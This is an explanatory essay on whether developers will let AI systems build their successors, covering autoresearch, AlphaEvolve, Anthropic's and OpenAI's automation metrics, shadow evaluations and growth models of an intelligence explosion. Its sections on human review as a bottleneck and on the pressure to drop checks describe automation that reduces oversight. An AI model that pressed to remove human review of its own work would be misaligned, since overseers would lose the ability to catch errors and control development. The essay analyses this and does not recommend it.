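# Will competing AI developers and states let AI systems build their own successors?

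## What it means for AI to build AI

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop new AI systems. It ranges from completing a line of code to carrying out a whole research project. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable so far, already use AI in this way. The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026 describes research agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) writing and running code, repairing research infrastructure and conducting experiments. In some projects the agents also propose ideas and test them, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

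The most extreme form of AI building AI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors, which then do the same, all without human work. Nobody has disclosed a system that does this, but OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Whether competition will bring developers to this point depends partly on what work goes into building AI and how much of it machines can do.

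### How developers make a frontier model

A large language model is a huge collection of numbers, called weights, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. To make one, developers first gather text and code and then clean it. The explainer *Understanding AI* points out that this takes far more than scraping websites, because poor data gives poor predictions. AI already does much of this cleaning. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with company researchers and outside experts. It found that developers were using language models at massive scale to filter training data, a job that used to need human judgement. Models may also write some of the data. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report,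 calls it plausible that current models are already producing better training material for the next ones.

In pre-training, the next stage, a program runs through the data and adjusts the weights slightly at each step to improve the predictions. Since a full-size run ties up an enormous number of chips, researchers try their ideas on small models first. A researcher thinks of a network design or a rule for adjusting the weights that might help, writes the code, starts the run, makes sure it does not crash and reads the result. Agents can do most of these tasks. They also suit the way the field advances. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, largely through many small changes and only occasionally through a breakthrough.

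A pre-trained model can continue a text but needs further training to be much use as an assistant or an agent. Developers show the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens behaviour that scored well. Reinforcement learning needs many practice environments, each with a task and a way of grading it. At the workshop, an employee of a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand of them, far more than he could have built himself. Models also grade the attempts.

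The developer then tests what the model can do and what harm it could cause. Here too, an AI model can mark the answers, but deciding what to test is harder to hand over. All these stages depend on the software that spreads the work across a data centre, the small programs (kernels) that carry out the arithmetic on each chip, and the chips themselves. AI has improved parts of all three.

Toner and colleagues divide this work by job. Research engineers write and debug code, monitor experiments, build environments and collect data. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas should get scarce computing power. AI appears to help most with the engineering. A company also has to raise money, hire people and buy hardware, and someone would still have to pay for the chips even if a model could do all the research.

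### A later model, not a live rewrite

Today's language models help build their successors by producing code, data and experimental results, which go into a different model that the company trains later. A model's own weights ordinarily stay fixed while it carries out a task. This differs from the popular picture of a self-improving AI that edits its own mind as it runs and gets smarter by the minute. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, carried by the Los Angeles Times in September 2026). AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* likewise describes specialised tools that researchers join into automated workflows, rather than one entity modifying itself.

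*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of the research, includes systems that adapt their own "harness" during use. The harness is the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. These adaptations change the system but leave the underlying model unchanged.

In self-improvement, each AI system helps build its successor through a new training run. Each run requires chips and time, and it gives people a chance to review an agent's code before that code shapes a successor. Delegation here means letting AI do a piece of development without a person doing or checking each step. Much of this happens out of public view because companies often use a new model in their own research before they release it.

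### One small loop, step by step

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published *autoresearch*, a small version of this process that anyone with a single suitable graphics processor can run. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures results, and an AI agent may not change it. The second, about 630 lines long, contains the design of a small language model and the code that trains it, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of plain English in which the human tells the agent how to do its research.

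A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's Codex then takes over. In Data Science Dojo's description of the loop, the agent first reads the instructions and the training code. It then edits the code, perhaps changing the number of layers or the rule for adjusting weights. It trains the small model for exactly five minutes and checks the score and peak memory use. If the score has improved, the agent saves the change as the new starting point. Otherwise, it restores the old code. Then it tries another change. Karpathy expects about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 in a night.

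The score is "bits per byte" on text that the small model did not train on. If that text is $B$ bytes long and the model gave probability $p_i$ to each piece of text that actually came next, then

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \log_2 p_i .$$

A lower score means better prediction. Dividing by bytes keeps the comparison fair when the agent changes how the model splits text into pieces, and the fixed five minutes give every idea the same amount of time. Karpathy acknowledges that, because of this time limit, the loop finds the best model for one particular machine, so results from different machines are not comparable. The loop also discards any change that hurts on its own, even if it would have helped in combination with a later one.

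Tobi Lutke, the chief executive of Shopify, reported a 19% better score after running the loop on a custom model for one night, according to Noqta's *Andrej Karpathy Open-Sources Autoresearch*. This is one user's figure for his own model, and it is weak evidence about frontier models, which large teams have already tuned. Thickstun thinks such efforts by Karpathy and others have brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps.

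In this loop, the agent, Claude or Codex, improves a separate small model overnight, not itself. The agent is exactly as capable in the morning as it was the evening before, and the improved model is never used to do the research. The human chose the goal, the measure, the data and the time limit. The agent took over the hundred rounds of guessing, editing, running and comparing, work that makes up a fair share of a junior researcher's week.

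### AlphaEvolve

A year earlier, Google had moved a little closer to having AI build AI. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced an agent that improves computer programs through a process similar to breeding. The system keeps a population of candidate programs, whereas autoresearch keeps only the current best. Google's Gemini models alter some of the better candidates, an automatic evaluator runs and scores the offspring, and high scorers join the population as parents for later rounds. Keeping a varied population lowers the risk of getting stuck on one mediocre design. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a human programmer still starts the process by supplying the instructions, a first version of the code and the evaluator.

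AlphaEvolve stood out because Google used its output in its own software and hardware. The system, which uses Gemini, found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini's training. This made that kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, so Gemini had helped to speed up its own training. A scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve discovered recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and a simplified arithmetic circuit went into the design of a forthcoming Google chip. Google also reported that optimising a kernel now took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

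These are Google's own figures. If a 23% speed-up of one component saves 1% of the total training time, that component took up only about a twentieth of it. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%. To speed up the whole of AI development, AI has to help with nearly all of it, because the parts it cannot do end up limiting the overall pace.

AlphaEvolve and autoresearch also both need a score that a computer can calculate quickly and that reliably tells better from worse. Kernel speed is one, but there is no such score for whether a line of research is worth six months, and questions like that fill much of a research scientist's day. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (October 2026) describes an experiment that moves a step toward handling such questions. A system called A-Evolve-Training spent four rounds trying training techniques on a language model with 30 billion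 weights, using the results of each round to change its approach to the next, and achieved modest benchmark gains.

### From assistance to no human work

AI development can be automated to varying degrees, from using a code assistant to having a system that needs no people. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that automation is unlikely to arrive as one recognisable event. Still, some of the stages are easy to tell apart.

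At the lowest level of automation, a researcher asks an AI system for a function or a bug fix and checks the result. With more automation, the system takes on a whole project under supervision. Anthropic counts Claude as "leading" a piece of work when it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt, with people still supervising. OpenAI's "research intern", announced in September 2026, works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. At the highest level, AI systems drive the entire process, including the choice of what to work on. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (RAND, October 2026), Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found that AI already automates significant parts of AI research but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

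While that scale measures how much AI does, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposed one that measures how much people still matter. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham 2026) quotes it alongside some thirty other attempts to name such milestones. A field reaches "adequacy" when machines could just barely keep it going without any humans. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI systems would slow it more than losing the humans would, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would raise output. Supremacy is the most important milestone for competition, because beyond it every company that keeps people in the work works more slowly as a result. Before then, a company that removed all its researchers would fall behind, although it might already gain by dropping a particular check.

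Companies do not agree on what counts as recursive self-improvement. The Associated Press found that some use the term whenever AI helps improve models, and others only when AI does so fully autonomously. Anthropic takes the strict view. In a June 2026 essay that Cunningham quotes, it reserved the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor, and added, "We are not there yet." OpenAI, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, wrote that it saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. The two companies may well have been looking at much the same practice. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has used both senses, calling an AI that designs its successor the "maximalist" version and a compounding rise in the labs' productivity the "prosaic" one.

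The definition of AI building AI determines what a rule forbidding or permitting it would cover. Every frontier developer already does it under the loose definition, so a ban would reach ordinary coding tools. No developer meets the strict definition, and a ban based on it could miss a company whose staff approve all of the AI's work but read almost none of it. The strict definition is still more useful, provided that nobody takes the fact that no developer meets it as proof that AI contributes little to building AI.

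### Good's argument

In 1965, before any of these systems existed, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that the process could run away. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, he added, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

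The early steps of Good's argument are hard to dispute once one grants the definition. The weak point is "unquestionably", because the argument doesn't establish how much better each new machine will be. If every generation designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, capability grows nearly sevenfold after twenty generations and keeps growing. But if the gains halve each time, to 5%, then 2.5%, because the easy improvements run out, capability levels off about 21% above where it began, even though every machine still builds a better one, as Good's premises require. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise in 2010 with his proportionality thesis, which states that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The strength of the feedback loop depends on whether this thesis holds for AI research, which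 is an empirical question.

Good also treats design as the whole of the work. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, objected in Live Science that a system cannot recursively improve itself unless it can also enhance its training and its hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world. This is a good objection to an intelligence explosion that takes a weekend, but a weaker one to a slower version, since people can keep supplying chips and test sites while AI does the design. AI can also speed up AI development before it reaches Good's starting point, a machine that beats everyone at everything. AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training with a narrow skill and plenty of human help.

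### Will they, and should they?

Most arguments about this subject mix up whether competing developers and states will let AI systems build their own successors with whether anyone should allow them to. What they will do depends on their incentives, the technology and how much rivals can see of one another. To decide whether they should be allowed to, we have to weigh the benefits against the dangers and judge who has the right to take the risk.

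Whether companies will automate AI development is a separate question from whether they should. People often confuse the two, arguing that objections are pointless because automation is coming anyway, or that no sane company would do something so reckless. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to drive developers to automate as fast as they can, even if they consider the effects undesirable. OpenAI keeps its 2028 target while writing that rapid recursive self-improvement is not "necessarily an outcome we should pursue", and that whether to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in March 2026 that the company might fully automate its model development by the end of the year, and no later than 2027. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also thinks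 the companies are close, but calls the project "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

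## Measuring how much of AI development AI already does

Knowing how much of the work AI does now helps in judging a forecast like Musk's. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which measure their own use of AI and publish some of the results. Lines of code are the easiest measure to collect but the least informative. Counting tasks comes closer to measuring research because it can include work other than coding. The length of the jobs an agent finishes unaided gives some idea of how closely people have to supervise it. The hardest test is to give an agent a research question and see whether experts accept its answer.

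### Lines of code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, the shared software it runs and builds on. Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put Claude's share at 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

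Anthropic does the counting itself, using a system that attributes merged lines of code to Claude where it can. The company thinks the count is too low, because the system misses some of Claude's lines and because the lines not attributed to Claude include code that other programs generated automatically. There is little reason to doubt that Claude now writes most of the code. But the count gives a line that tidies up a log file the same weight as one that implements a new training method, and it doesn't record who came up with the idea for either.

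The total has also grown, with the typical Anthropic engineer merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that code, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times what the typical engineer merged in 2024. People are probably not typing more than before, since some of that 20% is automatically generated, and one employee wrote that they had last written code about five months earlier. Still, AI's share could reach 80% mainly because AI adds code, while people write about as much as before.

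Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but without Claude, Anthropic would presumably have left the errors unfixed, so the fixes shouldn't count as four years of human research that AI has replaced. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

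Thomas Kwa works at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. In a personal analysis of the eightfold figure, which some of his colleagues dispute, Kwa starts with how other work limits the gains from faster coding. Suppose a researcher spends half the week on code and half on everything else, and every project needs the two in fixed proportion. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could finish only twice as many projects, and so produce only twice as much code. For code output to rise eightfold, either AI must also have sped up the other half of the job, or each project must now use far more code than before.

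### From 80% of the code to a share of the research

Consider an imaginary team whose research used to take 1,000 hours a month. Writing code took 300 of them. The other 700 went on choosing questions, designing experiments, watching training runs, interpreting results and arguing about what to do next. AI now writes 80% of the lines. It gets the more routine ones, so suppose that a person would have needed only three-quarters as long for one of its lines as for an average line. The work AI has taken over then comes to

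$$300 \times 0.8 \times 0.75 = 180 \text{ hours},$$

or 18% of the research. If the team also spends 50 hours a month instructing the agents and checking their code, the net saving is 130 hours, or 13%.

More generally, if $c$ is the fraction of research time that went into coding, $s$ is AI's share of the lines and $d$ is the difficulty of its lines relative to the average, then AI's coding amounts to a fraction $c \times s \times d$ of the research. The result is very sensitive to $c$. For a team that used to spend 600 of its 1,000 hours on code, the same 80% share of lines, with $d = 0.75$, would amount to 36% of the research.

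These numbers are invented, and the example deliberately ignores any help AI gives with the other 700 hours. Agents do help with that work, for instance by watching runs and working out why they crashed. The 18% is therefore based only on the coding figure, and AI's real share of the team's research could be larger. Measuring that share requires looking at the other tasks too.

### Anthropic's index of tasks

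In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of AI development AI already does. According to Globaia, a website that charts trends in AI, the index divides the work of making Claude into 378 kinds of task, from designing experiments to repairing a broken training run. Each kind gets a monthly rating on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI.

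Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* sets out the main levels of automation. At automation level 0 (AL0), AI plays no part. At AL3, "collaborates", it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", a person only sets the task and supervises. An AL5 system would notice a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without a person.

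The share of the work that Claude led rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 1% in March, 3% in April, 12% in May, 14% in June, 22% in July and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above. That includes the 26% Claude led, so roughly two-thirds of the work was at "collaborates" itself. None had reached AL5. A year earlier, most of the work was at a lower level, where AI only assists.

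Claude does the rating, using Slack messages and other internal records. Because a model may be unreliable at grading its own contribution, Anthropic asked staff to rate some of the same tasks. Claude's rating matched a staff member's exactly 59% of the time and came within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task gave the same rating only 35% of the time, so on this evidence Claude's ratings are at least no more erratic than a person's.

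However, the 26% depends on the distinction between "collaborates" and "leads", which are adjacent levels. A rater that was consistently a little too generous could be within one level of the staff's ratings nearly every time and still rate far too much work as "leads". According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk and that developers have no standard method for such measurements.

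A cut-off can also make gradual change look sudden. If Claude needed slightly less direction each month on many similar tasks, a large group could cross from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time. The jump from 3% to 12% between April and May may partly reflect this. The index also rates work as "leads" whether the supervisor studies Claude's result for a day or approves it after a glance.

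The quarter of the job that AI leads is also concentrated in certain kinds of work. Epoch AI applied its scale to 62 tasks that it thinks make up research and engineering at frontier developers generally. In its June 2026 ratings, AI led in writing and reviewing code, generating training data and launching runs. People still chose what to work on, decided what to release and allocated computing power, and AI only helped them think. Epoch AI calls these ratings best guesses, but if they are roughly right, the share of tasks that AI leads could rise a lot before it included the decisions that set a company's direction.

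### Agent workdays at OpenAI

OpenAI instead measures how long its agents run. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, the agents' total was below the human total.

AISI's leaders gave a higher figure in a letter to the British prime minister, published on 30 November. According to Inc. Russia, they wrote that the average OpenAI researcher now directs nearly six workdays of agent labour a day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. In September, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the agents' work would have cost about twice what the researchers earned, excluding shares. If the letter and OpenAI's own post use the same measure, agent labour per researcher almost doubled within a few months. But OpenAI supplied the data, so AISI's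 figure isn't an independent check.

An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as a full workday by this measure, so six agent workdays are not equivalent to the output of six extra researchers. Use also varies widely around the average. In August, the median member of the research organisation used a little over $600 of agent time a day, while someone at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in that organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

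How the agents spend their time is more informative. OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of research defined by Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with marked increases in technical help and in the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share.

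OpenAI's post reports that its researchers are using human technical support less, which is better evidence of AI taking over people's work than the totals are. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal technical support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. Researchers seem to be asking the agents instead.

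### How large a job an agent can finish

A quick fix and a two-day investigation can each count as one task, so it also matters how big a job AI can do before someone has to step in. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person, not how long the agent runs. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had one of twelve hours two years later. METR put a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what METR's current tasks can measure.

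An agent with a twelve-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so a researcher can't hand over twelve hours of work without someone checking the result. Benchmark tasks also come with a clear goal, whereas researchers usually leave a lot unsaid in their requests.

OpenAI's figures for its own research suggest that this makes a big difference. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged success, and OpenAI left out the cases the classifier could not decide. Agents from early in the year did some of these tasks, so the newest agents may do better. But these results are well short of what one would expect from the benchmark horizons.

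OpenAI aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and says that, by its own measurements, it succeeded. It gave no threshold for success, and the definition specifies human direction, so an agent that needs correcting several times could still qualify. OpenAI says the automated researcher it plans for 2028 would also work "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend).

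Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on the most open-ended tasks its staff gave it reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if another Claude model judges that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. In one case, after an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally take two or three days. But staff choose which tasks to give Claude and learn from experience which requests are likely to work, so the rising success rate reflects better-chosen tasks as well as better agents. People who trust an agent more may also give it harder tasks, which would lower the rate.

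Claude already outperforms people by a wide margin when the goal is a number that a computer can check. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview had reached about 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a speed-up of real training, because it depends on how much the starting code can be improved.

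Judgement is harder to score, but Anthropic tried to do so using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, better 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview better 64% of the time.

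The researchers had gone wrong in all 129 cases, so this result doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than the staff. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the human's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude can often find a better step after a person has made a poor choice, which would make it a useful second opinion. To run an investigation alone, it would also have to match people when they choose well.

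### Whole projects

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project that Claude agents had carried out almost entirely by themselves. It tested whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it performed as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers scored 23% after about a week. The agents scored 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-size models.

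The agents in that project, like the agent in Karpathy's autoresearch, could always check a score to see whether they were getting closer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without such a score. The team, from Princeton, AISI and several other institutions, devised a "shadow evaluation", in which an agent takes on the central question of a good paper that is not yet public and the paper's authors grade its answer. The agent cannot look the answer up, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

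The study used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One studied the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other tried to build a detector that warns when the data going into a certain type of model that works on tables has drifted from the model's usual data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 got five days plus a one-day extension, $3,000 for its own running costs, credits for graphics processors, a virtual computer and access to the open web. It could start helper agents and send its drafts to AI reviewers.

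The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired graphics processors that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable rewrite. Kirgis and colleagues had polled their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the question about errors expected the agents to get stuck on ones they could not resolve. The original authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas.

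They still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small data sets, often hand-picked or artificial, and had dropped an idea as soon as the first results were disappointing. In the detector project, the agent considered and discarded six approaches within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts cannot show that every attempt would fail. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, found its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

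The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. Both agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, although the agents knew about it.

To check whether the agent software was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own coding tool. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending its money in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and leaving little for a proper test of its best candidate. It did find a data set with real drift, an improvement, but again made no novel contribution.

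Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core members of their team already thought runaway self-improvement was unlikely in the near future. These would be serious concerns if the rejection had been narrow, but they explain little of why the scores were so low.

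It is less certain that the result still holds or matters much to a frontier developer. Anthropic had deliberately limited its Fable 5 model's ability to do frontier AI research, so the team couldn't test the company's strongest model. By November a later version, Fable 5.2, topped Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Developers also may not need conference papers to improve their models. Anthropic, like Genewein and colleagues, thinks that most progress comes from many small improvements. If that is right, agents that fail at original research could still make most of the improvements to the next model. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

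### What the companies don't report

Toner and colleagues found that public evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Anthropic and OpenAI have released more in 2026 than before, but neither has published how its researchers divided their time before they began using agents, which is needed to convert a share of code into a share of research. The two companies also can't be compared, because Anthropic publishes the share of tasks that Claude leads, OpenAI publishes agent workdays, and there is no way to convert one into the other.

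Neither company reports how much AI-written code a person reads before it goes into use. At Anthropic, Claude reviews every proposed change, and the company admits that human review has become a bottleneck. It also doesn't publish how often supervisors reject work that Claude has led. If they send back a third of that 26%, people are still in charge of it, but if they send back almost none, an outsider can't tell whether the work is excellent or nobody is looking closely.

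The published evidence also leaves out failed projects. The company has reported the project in which agents got 97% of the way, but not how many others it has given to agents or how many of those failed. A developer that tries twenty projects and publishes only the best one can make its agents look far more reliable than they are.

Surveys of employees do not fill these gaps very well. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, which relied partly on a survey about model use, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the sample size and question wording, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

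Outside evaluators can better measure how much of the work AI does when they have direct access to a developer. Between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, fully autonomously, to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". According to Globaia's account, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR thought this left the public relying on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

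Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own employees. OpenAI thinks the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. For now, OpenAI does this voluntarily and chooses what to measure.

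## Estimating what a developer gains by automating its research

A developer that hands research to AI hopes to reach a better model sooner. Its gain is the speed-up, which is how many times faster AI progress is with AI's help than without it. The share of code AI writes and the share of tasks it does don't measure the speed-up, because the work left to people takes as long as before.

### The bottleneck formula

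Suppose AI does a share $p$ of the work, $k$ times faster than people would, and people do the rest at their usual pace. If a project used to take a year, the people's part now takes $1-p$ of a year and AI's part takes $p/k$. The speed-up is therefore

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}.$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs on many processors. If AI does its share of the work 50 times as fast as people would ($k = 50$), automating 80% of the work gives a speed-up of $1/(0.20 + 0.016)$, or about 4.6. Automating 95% gives $1/(0.05 + 0.019)$, or about 14.5. Faster AI would hardly help in the 80% case, because the 20% still done by people would limit the speed-up to 5 even if AI took no time at all.

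The same arithmetic shows how much keeping a person in the work slows progress. Suppose a 20-week project ends with a week in which people review the results. If people do everything, dropping the review saves 5% of the time. If AI does the other 19 weeks' work 50 times faster, that work takes 0.38 weeks, and the review takes up 72% of the 1.38-week project. Having AI do the review at the same speed would then raise the overall speed-up from 14.5 times to 50. The review still takes a week and may catch just as many mistakes, but keeping it now holds back progress far more.

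Genewein and colleagues expect that, throughout the economy, tasks that still need people will become bottlenecks and so come under more pressure to be automated. A company can also hire more reviewers, or start the next project while they work, which keeps its chips busy even though each result still has to wait. These remedies help less with decisions that only a few senior people can make, such as which line of research to back or whether a new model is safe to use inside the company.

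In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert applies Amdahl's law to the agents themselves. He writes that a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 tasks a day. Agents that run on similar models also tend to come up with similar ideas, so adding more brings repetition. He expects AI to become central to building AI, but he thinks these frictions will cancel much of the gain and progress will be closer to linear than explosive. He also argues that agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers get many ideas to work together in one model.

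This is an experienced practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, but it fits the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents did all the engineering and still chose poor experiments. Lambert's remaining friction is human control over who gets the chips, which he expects to continue because companies will not leave billions of dollars of hardware to an AI system. He may be right, but companies would be choosing to keep that control, and the bottleneck formula shows how they would give up a larger speedup by doing so as AI took over everything else.

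The formula also treats $p$ as fixed, whereas each new model can do things the last one could not. In the model presented in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology lets a developer get more AI research from the same chips and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The shrinking share matters a great deal when tasks depend on one another. If people still do 5% of the work, a thousandfold increase in AI labour can't raise the speed-up above 20, but an AI model that automates half of that 5% can nearly double the limit.

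### When progress would accelerate by itself

Faster research can produce a better model, which then speeds up research further. Some feedback loop of this kind certainly exists already, but people disagree about whether it is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let $A$ be software efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given level of performance, and let $R$ be research effort. Efficiency then improves at the rate

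$$\dot{A} = R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The other exponent, $\beta$, measures how much harder improvements become to find once researchers have made the easy ones.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software improvements also make models cheaper to run, doubling $A$ lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ grows in step with $A$. Replacing $R$ with $A$ in the equation gives a growth rate of

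$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = A^{\lambda-\beta},$$

leaving out a constant. Growth speeds up as $A$ rises only if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or in other words if $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1. In plain terms, each doubling of research input has to more than double software efficiency.

A small difference in $r$ can determine whether the gains from each round of research grow or shrink. If $r$ is 1.2, doubling the research input eventually multiplies efficiency by 2.3. If that gain multiplies the research input by 2.3, the next round multiplies efficiency by 2.7, and the one after by 3.3. If $r$ is 0.8, the same doubling yields 1.7, then 1.6, then 1.4, and the process dies away. Good's argument is missing the premise that $r$ is greater than 1, which researchers can try to test by estimating $r$.

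In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that automating all of AI research could set off a "software intelligence explosion". In such an explosion, better algorithms and data alone would produce very rapid progress on existing chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, took 1.2 as its central value for $r$, within a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The central value implies an explosion, but values in the lower part of the range rule one out.

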